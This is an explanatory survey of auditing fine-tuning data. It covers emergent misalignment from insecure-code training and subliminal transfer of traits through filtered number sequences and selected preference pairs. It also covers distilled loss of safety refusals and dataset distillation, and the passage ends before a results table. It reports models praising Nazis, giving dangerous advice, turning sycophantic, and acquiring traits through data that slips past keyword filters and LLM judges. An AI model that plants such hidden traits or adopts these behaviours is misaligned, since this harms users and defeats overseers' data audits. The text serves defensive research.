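# Auditing what a fine-tuning dataset will teach a language model

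## What does it mean for a dataset to instil a behaviour?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developers train it to continue large amounts of text. The pretrained model predicts text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers shape its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the kind of answer they want. Auditing a fine-tuning dataset means working out how training on it will change the model, or has already changed it, including in ways the people who assembled the data did not intend.

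Commercial models do pick up such unintended traits, as OpenAI describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. Much of this came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had trained that personality with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a scoring rule rewards some of them. The rule favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. But the habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI's explanation is that rewarded answers contained the tic, developers reused model-written answers as fine-tuning data, and training on them made the tic more common, creating a loop. A search of GPT-5.5's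 fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

It is unclear how much of this behaviour was due to the fine-tuning data, because the reward started it and OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5.5 trained without the creature examples. The presence of goblins in both the data and the answers makes a causal link plausible but doesn't establish one.

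### How fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example consists of a prompt and a response. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that response more probable after that prompt. The model can also learn to rely on anything that correlates with the responses. For example, *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how a model trained on a coding dataset with unusually formal prompts may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. The paper also reports that when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said no and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13.

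Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The model therefore learns from the differences between the two responses. If the chosen ones tend to be slightly longer or more flattering, the model can learn to write longer or more flattering responses, even if no single response in the dataset looks odd.

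LoRA can do either with less compute and memory than training all the weights. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes with W + BA. The width of the narrow matrices, called the rank, limits how complicated BA can be.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

"Behaviour" here means a tendency that shows up in a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. To measure a behaviour, researchers write prompts where it could appear, sample answers, and score each one against a written rubric. The scorer is usually another language model, called an LLM judge. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, wrote 100 questions for each behaviour they studied. Their rubric for validating distressed users' feelings runs from −5, for an answer that deals only with the facts of the situation, to +5, for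 one that says outright that the feelings are valid.

The score depends on the judge as well as the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) had two judge models score the same 100 completions for alignment and found only moderate agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect). Their main judge gave identical scores 94% of the time when they ran it again. So a judge can be very consistent and still apply the rubric differently from another judge.

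With a measure in hand, the claim that a dataset instils a behaviour becomes a comparison. Write B for the measured rate of the behaviour, M for the starting model, D for the dataset and D′ for whatever D is compared with:

effect of D = B(M trained on D) − B(M trained on D′)

D′ can be empty, in which case the comparison is with the starting model. It can also be a control dataset that differs from D in one respect, or D with some examples removed. Comparing D with each of these tests a different claim. The experiment that did most to draw attention to unintended effects of fine-tuning depends on its controls.

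### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues published that experiment in 2025, and it later appeared in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability, without any warning. The resulting model's answers to questions unrelated to code included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

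Their judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance, so neither figure can be interpreted without knowing which questions were asked. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the gap to selection, since the team had picked the eight afterwards for showing interesting behaviour.

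*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither produced broad misalignment, so neither coding data in general nor the vulnerable code by itself explained the effect. Betley and colleagues hypothesised that giving someone insecure code implies malice only when they haven't asked for it. An auditor who read only the assistant's answers could not have told the two insecure datasets apart.

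Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the basic finding on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using a stricter grader and 44 questions. They then extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 queries in each. Training on the incorrect answers produced misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same queries did not.

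The "legitimate purpose" control is less reliable. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that dataset with seven random seeds and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added wording to those questions that resembled the training prompts (class materials, "for legitimate purposes only"), 7.1% of answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, Nadaf found no separation between the two insecure datasets: 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on plain insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version. That is one model with a different judge, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it does mean that the control's result can't be assumed to hold for another model.

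### Why the model, the recipe and the seed belong to the claim

The choice of D′ can change the size of an effect considerably. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) measured average alignment on the eight questions before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on secure code, and after fine-tuning on insecure code. The last two columns below show each possible baseline score minus the insecure-code score.

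| Model | Before | Secure code | Insecure code | Drop from "before" | Drop from "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.4 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 25.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 32.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 35.3 | 30.0 |

The baseline hardly matters for the GPT models. For Qwen3-235B, about a third of the drop also occurs with harmless code, so attributing the whole drop to the vulnerabilities would overstate their effect.

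The starting model matters even more. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on the insecure and secure datasets, using LoRA and two random seeds. The seed sets the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned with insecure code than with secure code on both seeds. Three more were on only one seed. Llama-3.1-70B was among these three, so a single training run could have produced either result. By contrast, reckless medical advice made all 12 models they trained on it misaligned, though the test questions in that experiment were much closer to the training data.

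The training recipe can also determine the outcome. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment until later in the run. Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of its default. This shrank the gap between the insecure and secure versions from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

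The text around the answers also affects what a dataset instils. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model took up both habits. When they trained on the same answers but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example, then left it out at test time, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already prompted the model to use Spanish, so training changed its general habits less.

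"This dataset causes misalignment" is therefore shorthand for a fuller claim that specifies the starting model, the training recipe, the comparison data, the test prompts and the spread of results across seeds.

### What an auditor may want to know

Often the auditor has a trait T in mind and wants to know whether the dataset will produce it. In other cases the trait has already appeared, and the auditor wants to find the examples responsible. Traits that nobody has anticipated are harder to find, because a behaviour evaluation needs prompts and a rubric written for a particular trait.

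Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* addresses all of these using Dolci, a set of about 260,000 DPO pairs used for the open Olmo models. Goodfire, which sells a tool for this purpose, reports that its forecasts of which behaviours training would strengthen or weaken matched the outcome with an R² of 0.9. It also traced a loss of caution about harmful requests to particular pairs, in many of which the chosen response went along with a fictional framing. Ai2, which develops Olmo, describes the same tracing. The dataset also contained a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die of the smell. The chosen responses wrote the scene and the rejected ones declined, so training made the model write such scenes enthusiastically, a behaviour no one would have written a test for.

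What an auditor can do also depends on timing and access. Before training, the least demanding audit needs only the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), an LLM judge reads a dataset and lists, most likely first, the changes it expects in a model trained on it, including changes on unrelated prompts. Reading the text gives little evidence of a trait when the examples that transmit it seem unrelated to it, as in subliminal learning. An auditor who also has the starting model's weights can run the data through the model and examine its activations, the internal numerical states it computes. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels did this for the DPO stage of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Their predictions of how the model's values would shift had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual shifts.

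After training, auditors can measure T directly instead of forecasting it. Finding the examples that caused it usually requires both the data and the trained weights. Influence functions, for instance, use gradients to estimate how much each example affected the model. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through a company's interface have their data and can query the trained model, but they can't see its weights.

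### The retraining test

A claim that certain examples are responsible for a trait is a claim about how a model would behave if it were trained on different data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if an example were removed or given a different weight. The most direct way to check is to make that change, retrain the model and compare the outputs. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general recipe for doing this.

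*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a simple removal test. Its designers planted false facts in the training data, such as that an Italian cheese came from Canada. They removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each altered entity, retrained the model, and counted how often it still repeated the falsehood. Such a test is not very informative unless everything else stays fixed. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), every run uses the same 64,000 SFT examples in the same order. The runs differ only in how they treat 1,600 selected examples, which are deleted, given double weight, or rewritten so that their responses show more or less of the behaviour.

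Removing data changes a model even if the examples are chosen at random, so the test needs a baseline. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and 18.72% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. Removing the 6,000 examples that an influence-function method ranked as most responsible lowered the rate to 12.15%, while removing 6,000 at random lowered it to 13.94%. Random removal threw out about half of the bad advice and half of the harmless conversations, and it probably shortened the training too. The method therefore improved on random removal by only 1.8 points, a difference small enough to be worth checking with other seeds.

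A drop well beyond the random baseline is good evidence that the removed examples mattered. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret. If 500 examples all teach the same habit and any 100 of them would be enough, removing 400 changes nothing, even though every one of them was teaching it. The test also takes a lot of compute, since each method, trait and seed needs its own training run, so researchers usually scale the experiment down. For their main experiments, Rosser and Lee trained LoRA adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data that the model's developers had used.

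## Why is reading the data not enough?

A dataset can give a model a trait even when no single example contains anything suspicious, so checks that assess one example at a time can miss it. Looking at the data first still makes sense, because retraining a model to test a dataset is expensive. A person can read a sample, a keyword filter can search the whole dataset for suspicious words, and an LLM judge can score every example. These checks work well for insults, dangerous instructions and unusual words such as "goblin", because each of these is visible in a single example.

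### The number-sequence experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the best-known case, subliminal learning, in a 2025 paper that later appeared in *Nature*. Their experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a language model a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation, such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, for instance to add up to ten values after 192, 437, 362, 144, 711.
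3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining prompts and answers, without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal and compare its answers with those it gave before training.

The student often comes to prefer owls. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a teacher that preferred cats and 25,800 number sequences. They asked each student 50 versions of the favourite-animal question, 20 times each. A student trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one with all its weights updated. The wording of the test also mattered. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite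 animal in one word, but mentioned their teacher's animal when given everyday requests, such as writing a short story.

After the filter in step 3, a keyword search finds nothing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also had LLM judges examine the sequences, and tried putting the sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method revealed the animal. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, so the signal depends on their order as well as on which numbers appear.

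Better judges might still miss much of the signal, because it seems to come from accidental connections in the model's weights, which a reader could not work out from the meaning of the text. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the signal depends on learned associations that a better judge could notice, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened a signal that depended on such associations, but the change in animal preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

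Some signals planted in ordinary prose also survive data screening, although Feng and colleagues note that people and LLM judges can often spot subtle traces of them.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a starting model, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and some training then changes the teacher's weights by Δθ_T. The student now takes one small gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. Using the approximation that Madl (2026) gives in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, the student's change Δθ_S satisfies

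Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≈ η × average of ‖J Δθ_T‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the learning rate, and J is a matrix that records how much each output would change if each weight changed slightly. The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's step therefore moves it towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that strengthened a trait, then to a first approximation the student's step also strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait.

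A student whose initial weights differ from the teacher's is not guaranteed to move in the direction of the teacher's training. The gap between their outputs would reflect all the differences between the two models, so closing it could move the student in a different direction.

The theorem does not fully cover the experiment. It applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher has only a system prompt. It also covers only a single training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change.

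*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens over many training steps, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same weights and was trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, where guessing would give about 10%. On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit classification. The average cosine similarity between the update and that direction was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well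 as before. So in this network, a very small bias at each step accounts for nearly all of the transfer.

### How ordinary preference pairs add up to a trait

The number sequences came from a biased teacher, but *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich et al., 2026) reports similar effects from selecting pairs in an existing preference dataset that nobody had written with the trait in mind.

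Their explanation rests on a regularity in the probabilities that language models assign to text. Write s for a system prompt, p for a user's prompt and r for a response. Then, approximately,

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

where φ(s) is a vector that depends only on the system prompt, ψ(p, r) is a vector that depends only on the prompt and response, and the angle brackets denote their inner product. The approximation gets better as the vectors get longer, and the researchers suggest thinking of about 10,000 entries.

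In this picture a trait is a direction. The owl direction is v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where s is the system prompt "You really love owls" and ∅ is an empty system prompt. A training example has a positive component along v when the owl prompt makes its response more probable. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that fine-tuning hardly changes ψ and mostly moves φ(∅), which determines how the model behaves without a system prompt. If the training examples tend to have positive components along v, then φ(∅) moves along v, and the model starts to behave as if it had received the owl prompt.

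The number sequences fit this description. Liu, Dong and colleagues prove in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) that a teacher's own answers are on average more probable with its system prompt than without it, so their average component along the trait direction is positive.

For a preference pair, with chosen response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻, the corresponding score is

w = [log Pr(r⁺ | s, p) − log Pr(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)]

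The score is positive when the trait prompt shifts the model towards the chosen response. Logit-linear selection computes w for every pair and keeps the pairs with the highest scores. Most pairs have nothing to do with owls, so their scores are small, but small scores can add up. For random vectors of length 1 with 10,000 entries, the component along any given direction v has an average size of about 0.008. If we pick 10,000 of these vectors whose components along v are all positive, the total along v is about 80. Along a typical other direction, positive and negative components mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. Real examples are not random vectors, but a dataset can have a strong overall direction in the same way, even though it is undetectable in any one pair.

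In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty, Aden-Ali and colleagues used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to score the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a general-purpose preference dataset, and kept the top tenth. For animal preferences they removed every pair that mentioned the animal, and for a language change they kept only English text. Models trained on the selected pairs brought up the animal in answers about unrelated subjects, or replied in a language absent from the data. One model, asked about personal budgeting, compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes. The same procedure produced a model whose answers expressed the ambitions of an evil ruler.

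*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on the selected pairs strengthened the target trait more than training on a random subset did. But with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and pairs from one public dataset, Feng and colleagues found that student models barely picked up a preference for owls when the DPO setting that keeps a model close to its starting point was weak.

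Using number sequences with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues found that a single example reveals little. The correlation between an example's score and its immediate effect on the student was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and the student's movement in the trait direction was 0.77 to 0.85.

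Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the effect to transfer between models because they assume ψ is roughly the same across models. A pair that pushes one model along its owl direction should then push another model the same way, and their experiments did find transfer across model families. Taken literally, this reasoning implies that number sequences should transfer just as well, but Liu and colleagues found that they transfer much more weakly. The shared part of ψ may therefore matter more for some kinds of data than for others.

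An auditor can compute w too, but only for a trait they have already thought of and put into a prompt.

### What carries the signal

Researchers disagree about what in the number sequences transmits the trait. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed token entanglement, in which making "owl" more probable also makes certain number tokens more probable because the model represents a large vocabulary in a much smaller space. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) then found that students still acquired the trait from tokens that were not entangled with it.

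Researchers traced the signal of a teacher's trait to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different next tokens. At most positions, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would write the same digit, so those positions reveal little about which animal the teacher prefers. A reader who has only the finished sequences can't tell which positions are divergence tokens, since that requires knowing what other teachers would have written.

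Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how the student turns it into a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a single vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned the preferences that the vector could induce directly, and the four that it could not induce did not transfer at all.

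Hadley and Gultepe found such a vector only in students whose teachers they had steered with a vector, not in students of prompted teachers. The results may conflict partly because the two groups derived their vectors differently. Blank and colleagues used the effect of the system prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests to talk about each animal. It is unclear how general the steering-vector account is.

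### Why an audit can work for one trait and miss another

Madl argues that these accounts can each be right for a different experimental set-up, because traits travel through different parts of a model. A check designed for one route can therefore wrongly clear a dataset that transmits a trait through another.

In a digit classifier like Kitkana and Arora's, Madl could predict transfer before training the student, using the cosine similarity between the student's first update and the change in weights that had produced the teacher. Across 54 kinds of noise images, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's eventual accuracy on digits. Computing it requires the teacher's weights, which someone auditing a downloaded dataset may not have.

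The same check was unreliable for small language models. Madl trained teachers based on Pythia-410M and Qwen3.5-0.8B to favour one token, such as "seven". Students then learned to match the teachers' next-token probabilities on random text. The favoured token was left out of the training loss, much as a keyword filter might remove it. But its average probability on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5 in Pythia and 0.6 in Qwen. The students learned the preference through related tokens such as "six", "eight" and "nine", because the model's output layer represents them similarly to "seven". Leaving the 100 most similar tokens out of the loss as well cut the probability in Pythia from 0.49 to 0.03. Leaving out 100 unrelated tokens of similar frequency made no difference.

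This route works even when the teacher and student start from different models. The preference passed from a Pythia teacher to RedPajama-3B, a separately pretrained model that splits text into the same tokens, about as strongly as it passed to another copy of Pythia. An auditor who assumed that different starting models prevent transfer would have missed this. However, matching a teacher's full probabilities gives a student far more information than training on its answers. When Madl trained students on number sequences that the teacher had written, again leaving out the favoured digit, the digit's probability reached only 0.017.

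Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, passed to a student model in another way. Madl trained the student, based on Gemma-3-1B, on a sycophantic teacher's probabilities, but left out those for words that directly express agreement or correction. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, and 59% when related words were also removed. The behaviour persisted when Madl combined the student's inner layers with the original output layer, so it lies mainly in the inner layers. Four audits missed it. This is a weaker kind of hidden transfer than learning to love owls from numbers, because the training prompts contained factual claims for the model to agree or disagree with.

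### How much of a trait gets through

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's loss of safety reaches its students. They weakened two 7-billion-parameter chat models' tendency to refuse harmful requests by changing their activations, then had them answer 1,000 harmless prompts. Students of the same model type trained on the answers with LoRA. The transfer ratio is

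τ = (student's harmful rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate)

so 0 means that nothing transferred and 1 means that the student became as much less safe as its teacher did. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that produced unsafe answers.

| Strength of weakening | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 τ | Qwen2.5 τ |
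|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama-2 students stayed almost as safe as the control until their teacher had become unsafe on nearly every request, whereas Qwen students became steadily less safe. A harmless-looking dataset can therefore come from a badly compromised teacher and have little effect on one model but a large effect on another. The answers may still have contained readable clues, because König and colleagues filtered them only for repetition and failed generations. They also didn't test whether disturbing the teacher's activations in a random direction would have a similar effect.

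As with emergent misalignment, the training recipe also matters. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning required LoRA and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that it required neither when the teacher was steered with a vector. Feng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They found that even training all the weights transferred the love of cats strongly when they used 500,000 different number sequences instead of 25,800. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. A failure to transfer may therefore only mean that there was too little data for that recipe.

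Auditors who test a small sample before a full training run can underestimate what the full dataset will teach. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on different amounts of unrelated data from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. LLM judges rated 10.7% of the students' answers unsafe after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. Small samples can also point to the wrong trait. When teachers were given a favorite animal, students of a tiger-loving teacher might at first prefer lions. The teacher's animal stood out above all the alternatives for only 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000.

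## Can a dataset be compressed into a few examples that show what it teaches?

A small random sample can mislead an auditor. Dataset distillation aims to construct a more informative small set by optimising a handful of synthetic examples so that a model trained on them turns out nearly the same as one trained on all the real data. Unlike the distillation of a teacher model into a student, it compresses the data rather than the model.

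If the synthetic examples were also readable, an auditor could read twenty of them to learn what a dataset of 200,000 examples teaches. The auditor wouldn't have to name a trait first, because distillation aims to reproduce everything that training on the full dataset changes. But researchers developed distillation mainly to make training cheaper or to protect private data, and they have tested it almost entirely on classifiers, measuring success by test score.

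### Optimising the data instead of the model

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, set the problem up as two optimisations, one inside the other. Write D for the real dataset, S for the synthetic one, ℓ for the average error and θ₀ for the starting weights. The inner optimisation trains the model on S. In the simplest version this is a single gradient step with learning rate η:

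θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇ℓ(S, θ₀)

The outer optimisation then adjusts S and η to minimise ℓ(D, θ₁), the trained model's error on the real data. Because θ₁ depends smoothly on the numbers in S, we can differentiate through the training step to find how each pixel of a synthetic image affects this error, then change the pixel to reduce it.

With this method, Wang and colleagues compressed 60,000 images of handwritten digits into ten, one per digit. A small network trained on those ten classified 94% of test digits correctly, compared with 99% after training on the full set. However, the ten images worked only for the starting weights they were optimised for, and they often looked like random noise because they encoded information about those weights as well as the digits. When the researchers optimised for many random starting points, the images showed recognisable features of each digit, but a network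 trained on 100 of them reached only 80% accuracy. Fine-tuning a language model also starts from one fixed set of weights, so examples distilled for an audit are prone to the same problem.

Differentiating through a long training run takes a lot of memory and can be unstable, so later methods set an easier target. In gradient matching, the synthetic data should push the weights in the same direction as the real data at each step. *AST* (2023) gives the objective as an average over starting points of

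Σₜ d(∇ℓ(D, θₜ), ∇ℓ(S, θₜ))

where d is a measure of distance, such as one minus the cosine similarity. Small mismatches can still add up over many steps. Trajectory matching, which Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, therefore compares the weights after a longer stretch of training. The researchers first train networks on the real data and save their weights along the way. They then start a copy from one of these saved points, t, train it on S for N steps, and compare it with the weights that real training reached M steps later, where M is much larger than N:

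‖θ_syn(t+N) − θ_real(t+M)‖² / ‖θ_real(t) − θ_real(t+M)‖²

The denominator is the distance that real training covered, so that the slow later stages still carry enough weight. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, training on one synthetic image per category gave 46.3% accuracy, compared with 36.1% for the best earlier method. Fifty images per category gave about 71.5%. Real training paths are hard to follow because they tend to zigzag. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes later variants that flatten or straighten them.

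### What gets lost even in an exact match

A tiny example makes the difference between reproducing training and explaining it easier to see. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts y as θx. We train it on three examples, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), with the loss ½Σ(θx − y)². The gradient is

Σx(θx − y) = (1 + 4 + 9)θ − (2 + 6 + 21) = 14θ − 29

A single synthetic example (a, b) has the gradient a²θ − ab. This equals the gradient of the three real examples at every θ if a² = 14 and ab = 29, which gives the point (3.742, 7.751). Gradient descent on this one example follows the same path as gradient descent on the three real examples, whatever the starting weight and learning rate. Both end at θ = 29/14, or about 2.07.

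The synthetic point compresses the dataset perfectly but explains very little. It resembles none of the real examples, and because it lies exactly on the fitted line, it doesn't show that they imply different values of θ. It also doesn't show that (3, 7) mattered most. Without that example θ would be 1.6, whereas without (1, 2) it would still be about 2.08.

The dataset (1, 2), (2, 6), (3, 5) also has the gradient 14θ − 29, so it compresses to the same point. In that dataset the third example pulls θ down from 2.8, while in the original it pulls θ up. Gradient matching preserves only the sum of the examples' contributions, and many datasets share the same sum.

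One synthetic point is enough here because the model has one weight. For linear regression with a single training step, Wang and colleagues proved that a synthetic set needs at least as many examples as the model has weights to work from every starting point. The proof doesn't cover language models, but they have billions of weights, so twenty examples are unlikely to reproduce fine-tuning exactly. An approximate match from one starting model is a more realistic goal.

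### What distilled images retain

The most direct study of what an approximate match leaves out concerns images. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) examined sets distilled from CIFAR-10 by four methods, including gradient and trajectory matching. They compared networks trained on distilled images with networks of similar accuracy that had either trained on all the real images but stopped early, or trained for longer on a small random subset. For all four methods, the networks trained on distilled images made predictions more like those of the early-stopped networks.

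In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network on real images for 300 iterations and tested it on distilled images as it went. Its accuracy on the distilled images stopped improving by about iteration 150, while its accuracy on real test images was still rising. This also suggests that distilled sets contain mostly what a network learns early in training.

If that also holds for language models, it is a serious problem for audits, because unintended traits can appear late in training, as misalignment did in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code run with DeepSeek-V3.1. A compressed set that captured only the early part of such a run could teach insecure coding without the misalignment.

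Distilled images are also fragile. Adding between 2 and 50 real images per category to ten distilled ones lowered the network's accuracy, so an auditor might not be able to test a distilled set by mixing it with ordinary data. Some of the information was in pixel values outside the range possible in real images. When Yang and colleagues clipped these values to that range for one method, accuracy fell from 58% to 44%.

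Individual distilled images did carry some meaning, though. The researchers used influence functions to link one image to the classification of yellow cars and another to cars in parking lots.

### Why text is harder to distil

Gradient-based optimisation needs to make small changes, which is possible with a pixel's brightness but not with a word. Early text methods therefore optimised embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents its tokens. The resulting embeddings usually fall between those of real words, so people can't read them. A model with different embeddings also can't train on them. Maekawa, Kosugi and colleagues (2024) note in *DiLM* that replacing each one with the nearest real word produces a string of unrelated words.

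Their solution is to optimise a language model that writes the synthetic examples. They first train this generator to imitate the real dataset. It then writes batches of examples, and the researchers compare the gradient of each batch with that of real data on a second model, the learner. In the batch's loss, each text counts in proportion to the probability with which the generator would write it:

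ℓ(S) = Σᵢ aᵢ ℓ(xᵢ), where aᵢ = p(xᵢ) / Σⱼ p(xⱼ)

These probabilities depend smoothly on the generator's weights, even though the texts are discrete, so training can make the generator more likely to write texts that improve the match. After training, the researchers sample many texts and keep a representative selection. The output is ordinary text, and the learner is BERT, an older language model with at most a few hundred million parameters.

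Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026), in *TAKE*, also have a language model, the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, write candidates, but they choose among them differently. They train a simple classifier on the real data and record how large a gradient each real example produces at 20 points during training. Examples with small gradients, especially early on, get high weights. The method then looks for a way to move all this weight from the real examples to 5,000 synthetic candidates that keeps the texts it moves between as similar in meaning as possible overall. The candidates that receive the most weight form the distilled set, which is again readable.

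The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on each kind of data. The tasks are to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2 and IMDb), sort news by topic (AG News), decide whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI).

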